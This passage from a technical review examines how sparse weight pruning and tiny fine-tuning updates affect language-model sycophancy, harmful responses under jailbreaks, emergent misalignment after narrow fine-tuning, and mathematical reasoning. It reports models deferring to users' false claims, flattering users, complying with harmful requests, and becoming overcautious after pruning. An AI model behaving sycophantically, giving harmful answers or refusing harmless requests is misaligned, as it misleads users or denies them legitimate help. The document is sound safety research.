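| User doubts a right answer | 3.33 | 2.97 | 14.05 | 8.53 |
| Reliable source doubts a wrong answer | 1.84 | 1.57 | 17.20 | 11.29 |

If Llama initially gives the right answer a probability of 1%, a shift of 6.14 raises this to about 82%, while a shift of 2.86 raises it to only about 15%. The same correction could therefore change the original model's answer but not the pruned model's.

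By this measure, pruning Llama removed 35% of the influence of a user's wrong assertion and 53% of the influence of a reliable source's correct one, so it reduced useful updating more than sycophancy. The trade-off was better in Qwen, where pruning removed 42% of the harmful influence and 25% of the useful influence.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether behaviour changed simply because pruning made the models worse at using their context. They used classification tasks in which arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual labels, so the model had to work out their meaning from examples in the prompt. After pruning, Llama's accuracy went from 90% to 88% on film-review sentiment and from 42% to 43% on news topics, while Qwen's rose on both. Each task had only 100 questions, so changes of a few points mean little, but the results show no sign of a general failure to learn from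 the prompt.

Overlap between the selected weights is further evidence of a connection. Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no opinion from the user. Of the 1,000 weights selected this way, 38.8% were also in the sycophancy set in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen. Two random sets of 1,000 weights drawn from 7 billion would almost never share one. Weights selected for factual recall overlapped with the sycophancy set by only about 1%.

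That control isn't perfect, because the recall questions were open-ended while the sycophancy and source questions were multiple-choice. Some of the overlap could come from weights that help the model handle multiple-choice questions, although the selection method protected the weights that mattered most for neutral questions of that type. The overlap is well below the 70% to 85% that Shapira and colleagues found when they repeated the sycophancy selection with new examples, so the two behaviours appear to share some weights but not all.

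### Is the model trying to please the user?

Shapira and colleagues think these results fit an account in which the model treats any claim in the prompt as evidence, and factual sycophancy occurs when it gives the user's unsupported claim too much weight. This differs from a common explanation, which is that training on human approval teaches models to please the user.

They tested this on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models by attributing the same wrong answer to different people. Credible outside sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source. Telling the models that only a private grader, rather than the user, would see the answer also made little difference, although separate checks showed that they understood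 the instruction.

The user still matters, since the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from someone else, such as the user's friend. The private-grader test is only indirect evidence about motive, because training could have produced a habit of agreement that persists when there is nobody to please.

The account matters for how people measure sycophancy. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But Opus also adopted a reliable source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. A stubborn model would therefore score well on a benchmark that counts only how often a model gives in to the user.

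The same trade-off appeared within single models without pruning. When anti-sycophancy prompts or steering made a model less likely to follow the user, they also tended to make it less likely to follow a reliable source. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for the GPT and Claude models and 0.90 for Llama and Qwen.

### Little effect on flattery

Sycophancy also includes excessive praise and excessive support for a user's personal choices. Removing the 1,000 weights mostly didn't reduce these behaviours, which is evidence against the idea that the weights control a general tendency to please.

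After pruning, the share of overly positive feedback on users' mathematics, arguments and poems rose from 49.4% to 49.9% in Llama and from 42.2% to 47.9% in Qwen. The average score on open-ended questions from ELEPHANT, a benchmark of excessive validation, fell by one point in Llama and by less than two in Qwen. The rate of reversing a moral judgement under pressure fell from 33% to 28% in Llama, but only from 54% to 52% in Qwen.

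Some of these tests are noisy. Zeroing random weights raised the positive-feedback score for arguments by about nine points in both models, so small changes on that test are weak evidence. Still, these tests show nothing like the consistent drop in flips on factual questions. Shapira and colleagues suggest that "sycophancy" may group behaviours that look alike but have different causes.

### Harmful responses share weights across topics

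Orgad and colleagues used the same pruning method to remove harmful responses from Llama-3.1-8B and from the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5. They zeroed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights. For an 8-billion-weight model, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights, at least forty times as many as in the sycophancy study.

These models normally refuse harmful requests, so a plain test would mostly measure refusal. Orgad and colleagues instead tested the pruned models under eight jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past refusals. The harmful requests came from a different dataset than the one used to choose the weights. An automatic classifier scored each response from 0 to 1 for how willing and specific it was. Scores dropped sharply in all three models and under every attack in the main experiments.

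Part of this drop occurred because the pruned models often went back to refusing. But scores also fell sharply when Orgad and colleagues prevented the models from refusing. The models then often produced incoherent text instead of usable harmful answers. Removing a matched random set of weights, or the weights that came next in the ranking, didn't have this effect.

To test whether each kind of harm has its own weights, Orgad and colleagues chose weights using examples of one kind, pruned them, and tested the model on another kind. They first removed examples that belonged to both kinds. For instance, a request for malware that steals personal data would count as both malware and a privacy violation. Pruning weights chosen only from malware examples greatly reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The weights chosen for different harms also overlapped substantially,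 but they had almost no overlap with the weights for trivia questions.

This effect is much broader than the sycophancy result, where pruning for factual deference had little effect on flattery. One reason may be that safety training teaches a model to treat many different harmful requests in the same way. Orgad and colleagues found that pruning reduced harmful responses with less damage to useful abilities in safety-trained models than in the same models before that training. They also tested OLMo 3, a 7-billion-weight model with published checkpoints, at successive stages of training. Pruning could weaken harmful responses beyond its effect on refusal only once the model had been trained to prefer acceptable responses over unacceptable ones.

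Not every ability can be separated this cleanly. Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge with the same method but couldn't do so without causing broader damage.

### What harmful-response pruning leaves in place

The pruned models could still refuse harmful requests, recognise them and explain why they were harmful. Pruning often made the models refuse even when the user only asked for an explanation, but once Orgad and colleagues got past those refusals, the abilities were largely intact. By contrast, removing the weights behind refusal weakened refusal and left the models able to produce harmful responses.

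This kind of pruning suppresses harmful responses but does not reliably erase the underlying knowledge. Further training on harmful examples restored much of the behaviour, although some of the restored responses had the form of a harmful answer without its useful content.

General abilities declined little in tests of reasoning, factual knowledge, mathematics and code. The largest loss was in following instructions, mainly because the pruned models became too cautious. They also refused harmless questions about financial advice more often, a subject close to ones that safety training teaches models to avoid. These side effects are one reason Orgad and colleagues present their results as evidence about how models work, not as a defence ready for use.

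### Preventing harm from spreading during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on bad answers about one narrow topic can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues tested whether it too depends on a small set of weights, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports.

The researchers first fine-tuned a model on bad advice about one subject and used its responses to choose weights. They then set those weights to zero in the original model and fine-tuned it. The resulting model still learned to give bad advice on that subject, but it misbehaved less on others. This happened in every model and subject they tested.

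In most cases, pruning weights chosen from one subject also limited the spread of harm after fine-tuning on another. Random pruning had no such effect. Pruning the weights that supported harmful responses also had no such effect, so harmful responses and the spread of harm seem to depend on different weights.

The test follows the edit less directly here than in the sycophancy study, because the model is fine-tuned after pruning. The result shows that the selected weights contribute to the general misbehaviour that narrow training can cause, but not that zeroing them would repair a model that is already misaligned.

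### Training 3% of the MLP units

Training gives less consistent results. O'Brien and colleagues trained about 3% of the MLP units in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which they chose with the probe-based method described earlier. To make the training data, they took questions from sources such as the Reddit forum AskHistorians and had Google's Gemini answer each one twice, once with a user's false belief added to the question and once without. They paired the prompts containing the false belief with the answers that didn't defer to it.

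They report in their abstract that the method matches or exceeds the best existing results on four benchmarks, including one made up of political questions. Their figures show that training increased the preference for sycophantic answers on that benchmark, although they say elsewhere that training reduced it. In the table below, higher scores mean more sycophancy. The first three rows are percentages of sycophantic choices, and the last two come from the Syco-Bench test suite.

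| Test | 2B original | 2B trained | 9B original | 9B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about language-processing research | 91.26 | 50.00 | 98.59 | 83.36 |
| Philosophical questions | 90.35 | 50.15 | 98.71 | 60.81 |
| Political questions | 50.22 | 79.60 | 74.20 | 86.13 |
| Copying the user's position | 4.39 | 2.68 | 4.25 | 1.80 |
| Accepting delusional statements | 2.90 | 3.30 | 3.00 | 3.43 |

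The rise in political sycophancy doesn't look like a typing error, because it was even larger when O'Brien and colleagues trained units chosen with a probe on the raw activations, reaching 86.41% in the smaller model and 92.18% in the larger one. The results also don't seem to show the claimed improvement on a separate set of open-ended questions. The smaller model chose the sycophantic response as often as before, and the larger model's rate rose from 33.33% to 44.44%.

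Even the large improvements are ambiguous. The smaller model ended at almost exactly 50% on two of the tests, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as choices between a sycophantic and a neutral response. A model choosing at random would also score about 50%. The paper reports no tests of general ability after training, so it is hard to tell whether the model learned to resist the user's opinion or became worse at choosing between answers. O'Brien and colleagues warn that training so few units can easily go too far and make a model forget other things.

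Changing about 3% of the units is enough to shift behaviour a lot, but those units may not be the ones responsible for sycophancy. Changing units chosen from the raw activations reduced sycophancy by similar amounts on the philosophy and language-processing questions, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't test randomly chosen units for comparison. They also didn't train the full model on the same data, so their claim to offer an alternative to full fine-tuning hasn't been tested in the most direct way.

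### Training selected attention heads

Chen and colleagues' 2024 method, Supervised Pinpoint Tuning, trains only the attention heads that path patching selects. According to O'Brien and colleagues, it reduced sycophancy more than full fine-tuning did and preserved the model's general capabilities.

O'Brien and colleagues got much weaker results when they applied the method to Gemma 2. After they trained 48 heads, the smaller model's sycophancy on language-processing questions fell only from 91.26% to 89.81%, and its scores on political and philosophical questions moved by about a tenth of a point. The larger model's scores changed by less than one point on all three tests. The method did better on delusional statements. It lowered the larger model's score from 3.00 to 2.30, while O'Brien and colleagues' own method raised it.

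This isn't a close repeat of the original experiment. O'Brien and colleagues used a 7-billion-weight Llama model to generate the training data for Gemma. The data also came from tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, while the evaluation used political and philosophical questions. The weak result may mean that the method needs data suited to the model or that its benefits don't carry over to different kinds of questions.

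In a more favourable test, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, applied the method to SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-weight model. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions with ChatGPT's help, trained the model on 800 and kept 100 for the final test. They presented each question with and without a user's opinion, and measured sycophancy as the share of answers that differed.

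Training 32 heads reduced this score from 0.24 to 0.03. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points when the user's opinion was present and by 2 when it was absent, so the model hadn't simply started ignoring the question. This is a strong result on the task used for training, but it comes from one training run and 100 questions.

Much of the reduction in sycophancy disappeared when Mytsyk and colleagues used a slightly different prompt, which asked the model to answer and also to predict what percentage of people would say "true". The sycophancy score after training was 0.19, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell by 12 points when the prompt included the user's opinion and by 15 when it didn't. They conclude that what the model learned from tuning a few heads on one form of instruction didn't transfer.

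The comparison with ordinary training on synthetic data supports that reading. When Mytsyk and colleagues trained on the same questions without restricting the changes to selected heads, sycophancy fell to 0.01 with the original prompt and 0.02 with the second, and accuracy improved with both. They used LoRA for both methods, unlike the published version of pinpoint tuning, which might do better. In this experiment, training only selected heads fixed sycophancy less reliably and, by their estimate, took about as much training computation.

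## How few trained numbers are enough?

The methods described so far limit which weights can change. Another way to keep an edit small is to let nearly every weight change, but only along a few preset directions, so training sets very few numbers. TinyLoRA, from Morris and colleagues, takes this idea the furthest, with 13 trained numbers. Those numbers alter weights throughout the model, so this isn't sparse editing, and it isn't evidence that mathematical ability is stored in 13 weights.

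### From LoRA to 13 numbers

LoRA trains both thin matrices in W′ = W + BA, so the number of trained parameters depends on the model's width. *LoRA-XS* (Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues, 2024) removes that dependence by deriving the thin matrices from W and freezing them.

They use singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions, and Σ holds a list of strengths, sorted from largest to smallest. An input along the first column of V comes out along the first column of U, multiplied by the first strength, and so on. LoRA-XS keeps the r strongest pairs of directions and trains only a small r × r matrix R between them:

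W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

When r = 2, R has four entries regardless of the size of W. Bałazy and colleagues argue that a trained matrix is roughly the sum of its past gradients, so its strongest directions should also suit later updates if the new task resembles the original training.

LoRA-XS still needs at least one number per matrix, which comes to 560 for a model with 80 layers and seven adapted matrices in each. TinyLoRA goes lower by writing R as a weighted sum of fixed random matrices,

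R = c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + … ,

and training only the coefficients c. Several weight matrices can then share the same coefficients. If all of them share a single one, training sets one number for the whole model.

For example, suppose r = 2 and P₁ has the rows (0.5, −1) and (2, 0.3). If training sets c₁ to 0.1, R has the rows (0.05, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.03). The 0.2 means that an input along the first direction now also produces output along the second, at 0.2 times the second strength. Another weight matrix that shares c₁ has its own singular directions, so the same 0.1 changes it differently. Training can only scale these fixed changes.

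Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, or 196 in total. Training 196 numbers therefore means training one per matrix, and training 13 means training about one for every 15 matrices.

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, but they are useless without exactly the same singular directions and random matrices. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, store the singular directions with each saved adapter so that any hardware can rebuild it. With r = 2, those directions take about as much space as a rank-2 LoRA, so most of the storage saving is lost.

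### What 13 numbers did for Qwen

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 8,523 hard mathematics problems using GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an RL algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and rewards each answer relative to the others. They then ran six mathematics tests. The table shows the results for four of them and the average of all six, in per cent.

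| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six | Share of full training's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 | – |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 49 | 91.5 | 74.2 | 12.6 | 55.5 | 49.6 | 62% |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 392 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 16.7 | 65.0 | 54.4 | 95% |
| 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 | 100% |

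Getting two thirds of the gain from 13 numbers is remarkable, but the figure is less reliable than it looks. Nearly two thirds of the 13-number model's improvement comes from AIME and AMC, two competition exams with only 70 problems in total. Morris and colleagues also took the first and last rows from an earlier project, SimpleRL-Zoo, so any difference in how the two groups ran the tests would appear as a gain or a loss.

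The baseline is a bigger problem on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In a separate experiment that trained only on GSM8K, Morris and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 numbers and to 95% with 120. But their main results list the same model at 88.2% before training and the 3-billion-weight version at 76.0%, and they don't explain the difference. Training 13 numbers added 15 points if the model started at 76%, but only about three if it started at 88.2%. Full training also adds less than four points on this test.

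When Kulkarni and colleagues trained the same model with RL, even ordinary LoRA raised its MATH-500 score by only 2.9 points, perhaps because the model's developers had already trained it with RL. Kulkarni's team sampled answers at random and cut them off at 1,024 tokens, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to doubt that training 13 numbers added ten points on that test.

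Their results for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no such training, are more informative. Training four numbers added 6.9 points on MATH-500, training 256 added 16.9, and training a LoRA with 81 million added 28.5. So training a few hundred numbers can raise scores substantially, although here the gain was well below LoRA's.

Training so few numbers doesn't require gradients. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimisation, which tests candidate values, fits a statistical model to the scores and uses it to choose the next candidates. With four numbers and the same random matrices, Bayesian optimisation added 10.3 points, compared with 6.9 for GRPO, and used about 30% of the computation. Part of the shortfall at four numbers therefore comes from the training algorithm. With eight numbers, Bayesian optimisation no longer had an advantage on this model and test.

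### Why might RL need fewer numbers than imitation?

Morris and colleagues found that SFT worked much less well than RL at these sizes. On GSM8K, SFT reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, compared with 91% and 95% for RL. They estimate that SFT needs an update 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Because the baseline is uncertain, SFT either improved the model by seven points or made it five points worse, but RL did better than SFT in both cases.

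They explain this by how much information the model has to absorb under each method. The SFT loss counts every token of the given solution, including wording and layout that don't affect whether the answer is right, so a tiny update has to use its capacity on all of it. In RL the model writes the answers itself, so the only new information is the reward, which is at most one bit per answer if it only marks answers right or wrong. Over many samples, whatever tends to earn reward adds up, while irrelevant variation cancels out.

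This argument makes it plausible that RL needs less capacity than SFT, but it doesn't explain why 13 numbers are enough. The GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, with four answers to each and three passes through the data, which gives 90,000 rewards and so up to 90,000 bits. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, so the argument's upper limit is more than 400 times what the update could store.

The comparison also changes both the training method and the source of the solutions, because SFT used solutions that the model hadn't written. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) tested a method between the two in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with RL and ordinary LoRA, then used it as the teacher for a second copy that had only a TinyLoRA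 update. The second copy wrote its own answers, and the teacher supplied a training signal for every token.

The student earned 10% more reward on mathematics problems than a copy that used TinyLoRA with RL directly for the same number of steps. On a simple reading of the information argument, a tiny update should have learned poorly from the teacher's signal, which is far denser than one reward per answer. SFT may therefore do worse partly because it trains the model to copy someone else's text. The result doesn't cleanly refute the information argument, because teacher and student started from the same model, and the teacher's signal may have consisted mostly of what RL had already found useful.

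### One trained vector per layer

A simpler explanation is that the model can already solve many of these problems and RL mainly gets it to do so. Morris and colleagues themselves suggest that the model may already have the knowledge and training may change only the style of its answers, for example by making them longer. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) similarly propose that LoRA quickly teaches the format of reasoning and leaves the model's knowledge largely unchanged. Their starting model had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, so it probably had considerable reasoning ability for LoRA to bring out.

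Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, tested the idea by freezing every weight and adding one vector to the residual stream after each layer. These are steering vectors trained with RL rather than calculated from contrast pairs. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with a vector of 4,096 numbers, for a total of 131,072 trained numbers, or about 0.0016% of the model. The table gives accuracy in per cent for models trained and tested on the same dataset.

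| Dataset | Model | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | Full RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
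| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

In the published version's abstract, Sinii and colleagues describe the vectors as matching full RL. "Close to" would be fairer for these figures, since the vectors trail full RL by five to seven points in five of the eight rows. The vectors beat full RL by seven points in one row, but LoRA beat it by nine in the same row. Sinii and colleagues tried few training settings, so the full RL run in that row may have gone badly.

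The near-zero starting scores are also misleading. An answer earned credit only if the model put it in a box, a LaTeX convention for marking final answers, so a correct answer without a box scored zero. Much of the jump from 1% to 70% may therefore come from the model learning to box its answers.

### How much of the gain is new ability?

A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), looked at what such vectors do. With vectors at every layer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.9% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.8% for full RL. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 25.8%, compared with 26.4%.

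Part of that gain comes from making the model less random. The untrained Qwen model scored 14.3% when it sampled its tokens but 24.8% when it always took the most likely one, which closes over a third of the gap to full RL's score. For Llama, the same switch raised the score from 11.7% to 21.5%, closing about two thirds of the gap.

Sinii and colleagues also trained a vector at one layer at a time. For the current token, a vector at the last layer can't affect calculations inside the layers and only changes the scores of possible next tokens. In Qwen it still closed more than half of the gap to full RL, mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt improved the untrained model by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

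This is good evidence that some of what RL adds is a better way of starting an answer, but it doesn't explain the whole gain. Vectors at middle layers did much better than the last-layer one, reaching about 40% in Qwen, and how they work is less clear. Sinii and colleagues assumed in their earlier paper that a vector can only amplify features the model already has. If so, the results show that the model already had the ability. But a vector added early passes through many non-linear layers, and these experiments don't rule out that it produces a new combination of features.

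### Why does it work so much better on Qwen?

Llama responds much less than Qwen to tiny updates. Morris and colleagues found that it barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers and needed about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. They estimate that Qwen models need about a tenth as many for the same performance. Kulkarni and colleagues also found small gains in the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, which GRPO improved by at most 1.9 points with four numbers or fewer. Bayesian optimisation did no better, so those few random directions probably offered little improvement.

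The information argument alone can't explain this difference, because the problems and the kind of reward were the same for every model. What each model had learned beforehand must also matter. Llama can still improve, since training 131,072 numbers brought it most of the way to full RL's performance in Sinii and colleagues' experiments. A few shared coefficients seem to happen to affect something useful in Qwen but mostly not in Llama.

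Qwen may have seen similar problems, or even the test problems, during its original training, a concern that Morris and colleagues also raise. A 26-byte update is far too small to store the answers to thousands of training problems, but it could help the model recall answers it had already memorised.

The 2025 AIME took place after the release of Qwen2.5, so memory of its exact problems can't explain the model's gains on it. With the all-layer vectors from *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 17.8% on the 30 problems. The untrained model, choosing its most likely tokens, scored 3.3%. The difference is about four problems, so it is weak evidence. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored zero both before training and after full RL.

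### Beyond mathematics, and new knowledge

Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics. Zhu and colleagues tested their teacher-and-student method on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and the TinyLoRA students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. These percentages include accuracy the untrained model already had, so they overstate how much the students learned where that model was already good. But the students clearly beat the untrained model in all four fields.

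Zhu and colleagues wanted small updates because they provably limit overfitting. If an update takes C bits to write down and training used m problems, then accuracy on new problems of the same kind is very likely to be within some margin of accuracy on the training problems or above it, and that margin grows roughly with √(C/m). For a 208-bit update and the 456,285 mathematics problems they used, their formula gives a margin of about 1.5 percentage points. For a rank-1 LoRA with 3 million 16-bit numbers, the margin is more than 100 points, so the formula guarantees nothing. The accuracies they actually guaranteed were 6 to 11 points below the students' accuracy.

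The general-knowledge questions covered medicine, law and other subjects, but they didn't test whether a tiny update can teach new facts. The guarantee applies to questions the student hasn't trained on, and answering those correctly depends mostly on facts already stored in the model. Answers again had to appear in a box, so some of the improvement may come from correct formatting.

The size of an update sets a hard limit on how many arbitrary new facts it can store, whatever the training method. A random ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so a 26-byte update could hold at most six of them, and a thousand would need about 4 KB. An update of a few dozen bytes can change how a model uses the knowledge it already has, but it can't add a large body of new knowledge.

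Morris and colleagues expect even larger models to need fewer trained numbers. In their results, training 16 numbers gave the 3-billion-weight Qwen model 29% of the gain from full training, while training 13 gave the 7-billion-weight model 66%. They suggest that a handful might be enough to train a model with trillions of weights for many tasks. This is a large extrapolation, and Zhu and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that such extreme compression preserves performance in models far larger than their 4-billion-weight model.

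## Does a small effective edit show that a behaviour is stored in a few weights?

If zeroing 1,000 weights makes a model less sycophantic, that doesn't show that sycophancy is stored in those weights, because a behaviour can depend on weights that don't store it. The result could mean that the behaviour needs those weights, that changing them is one of many ways to shift it, or that it is stored in them and nowhere else. These claims need different evidence, and experiments with small edits mostly support the first two.

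### Random weights train almost as well

Training a random subset of weights gave most of the gain from full fine-tuning in BERT, and in larger models the remaining gap often disappears. If a task depended on a few particular weights, training those should work much better than training others.

In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) picked a random set of weights before training and froze the rest. They tested three of Meta's OPT language models on 11 tasks, with 1,000 training examples per task. The table gives average scores.

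| Weights trained | OPT, 125 million | OPT, 1.3 billion | OPT, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.4 | 70.2 | 75.8 |
| LoRA | 62.0 | 70.8 | 75.9 |
| Random 0.1% | 62.1 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| Random 0.01% | 60.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 |
| Random 0.001% | 57.0 | 66.7 | 75.2 |

In the largest model, training a random 0.001% of the weights scored within a point of full fine-tuning. That is still about 130,000 weights, far more than the 1,000 in the sycophancy edit.

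The averages make the sparsest runs look somewhat better than they are, because many of the tasks are two-way choices on which guessing scores about 50%. On SQuAD, where the model has to produce an answer, the smallest model's score fell from 62.4 with full fine-tuning to 41.9 with the sparsest mask. More training data also widened the gap on one reading task, MultiRC, where the 1.3-billion-weight model scored 81.2 with full fine-tuning, 80.1 with a random 0.1% of weights and 72.2 with a random 0.001%. BitFit, which trains a fixed set of weights (the bias terms), scored 75.8, lower than the larger random set. Xu and Zhang drew the random sets only from the query and value matrices in attention, so the sets weren't completely random.

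Earlier studies usually treated random selection as a weak baseline. Xu and Zhang found that it needs a much larger learning rate, the step size for each update. Their sparsest runs sometimes worked best at a rate of 0.1, which made the other methods diverge. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose every weight has a gradient of about the same size g. To lower the loss by an amount D, k weights must each move about D/(kg), so with a thousandth of the weights, each has to move a thousand times as far. Xu and Zhang also measured less curvature in the loss when fewer weights could move, which makes large steps safer. A researcher who used the learning rate that suits full fine-tuning would therefore underestimate random selection, which may explain some of its poor results on BERT.

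Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, got similar results with SpaRTA, which trains randomly chosen weights from throughout the network except the token embeddings. They replaced each model's output layer with a small classification layer and trained that layer in full. The table shows their average scores on seven GLUE tasks for instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma (about 2 billion weights) and Mistral-7B.

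| Weights trained | Gemma | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1 | 89.3 |
| Random 5% | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| Random 0.5% | 82.4 | 88.7 |
| Random 0.04–0.05% | 83.1 | 88.6 |
| LoRA of the same size | 83.6 | 88.4 |
| Classification layer only | 56.2 | 84.2 |

In the last row, where every original weight was frozen and only the classification layer was trained, Mistral still scored 84.2. Its activations therefore already contained most of what these tasks require, and training the random weights added only about five points. Training them added much more in Gemma, but Gemma's run with only the classification layer seems to have gone badly, since it scored 37.1% on SST-2, a two-way task where guessing would score about 50%.

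Neither study compares random weights with weights chosen by a score such as Fisher information, and nearly all the tasks are classification or short question answering. They still weaken the inference from successful training to location, because if almost any large enough set of weights can learn a task, the success of a chosen set is little evidence of where the model stored the relevant ability. TinyLoRA also weakens it, since training its 13 numbers changes weights throughout the model. Reducing sycophancy by training 3% of the MLP units or 32 attention heads would help to locate it only if training an equally large random set, with its own well-tuned learning rate, did clearly worse.

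### Why zeroing is a stricter test

Random sets of weights do so well because gradient descent adapts whatever weights it is given. Zeroing involves no training. It sets the chosen weights to zero and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. If zeroing the chosen set weakens a behaviour and zeroing a matched random set doesn't, as in the sycophancy study, the difference must come from which weights were in the set.

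This control shows that the choice of weights matters, but it can't distinguish a behaviour that depends on only 1,000 weights from one that depends on millions, of which the selection picked the most influential. Suppose sycophancy depended on 1% of Llama's 7 billion eligible weights, or 70 million. A random 1,000 would include only about ten of them, and removing those ten would probably have no visible effect.

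A better comparison is with the weights that come next in the ranking. Orgad and colleagues tested this in their study of harmful responses and found that removing the next weights didn't have the same effect. That is decent evidence that the weights' influence on harmful responses falls off quickly down the ranking. In the sycophancy study, more than half of Llama's flips remained after the edit, so much of that behaviour must depend on something other than the edited weights.

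### What changes when training is free to change everything

The edits so far were small by design. Mukherjee and colleagues instead studied RL runs in which every weight could change and found, as described earlier, that most weights kept their old values. The changed weights were spread across nearly every matrix of every layer, in similar proportions. Only the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale activations, hardly changed. So even taken at face value, the sparsity isn't evidence that the effects of RL are stored in a particular part of the network.

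Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the original model, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. They did this with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps. In the repeat runs, 94.0% of the weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME ended at the same values as in the full runs, and every weight was within 0.0001 of its full-run value. Average test scores were slightly higher than in the full runs, rising from 40.3 to 41.9 for DPO and from 69.8 to 72.2 for PRIME.

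This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a weight barely moves during a full run, freezing it barely changes any step of that run, so the second run should roughly repeat the first. The result isn't fully guaranteed, because about 8% of the weights in the PRIME run received updates that later cancelled out. But it mainly confirms that the unchanged weights were unimportant to that particular training run. It doesn't show whether training a random set of weights of the same size would have reached the same scores through different updates.

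Separate runs also tend to change the same weights. When only the random seed differed, two runs shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, 59% of the weights changed in one run had also changed in the other, compared with 23% by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues take this as a sign of partly transferable structure in the original model. But it also counts against the idea that the changed weights store the behaviour, because weights that change whether the model is learning mathematics or general preferences are poor candidates for storing either. Perhaps some weights change more readily, whatever the model is learning.

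### Why do so many weights stay the same?

Mukherjee and colleagues think the main cause is the data. In most RL, the model trains on answers that it generated itself or was already likely to generate, so the gradients change little. To separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm, they ran SFT on correct answers sampled from the model itself, and about 91% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged, much like ordinary SFT. A penalty for drifting from the original model made almost no difference, since 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with it and 68.8% without it. The difference between RL and SFT therefore seems to depend largely on whether the model was already likely to generate the text it trains on.

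The number format is also part of the explanation. The models in the comparison store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If a training update would change such a weight by 0.00005, rounding restores its original value, and the weight appears unchanged when the two models are compared.

Altaf (2026) describes running into this problem in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. In the first experiments, which kept the weights in bf16 during training, 77% to 98% of them never changed. In the final experiments, which used a 32-bit format, at most about one in 100,000 stayed the same. Altaf also compared released versions of OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developers publish each stage of training. The SFT stage changed the weights by 9.8% of their overall size. The DPO and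 RL stages each changed them by less than half a percent and left 39% and 52% of the stored weights exactly the same, respectively.

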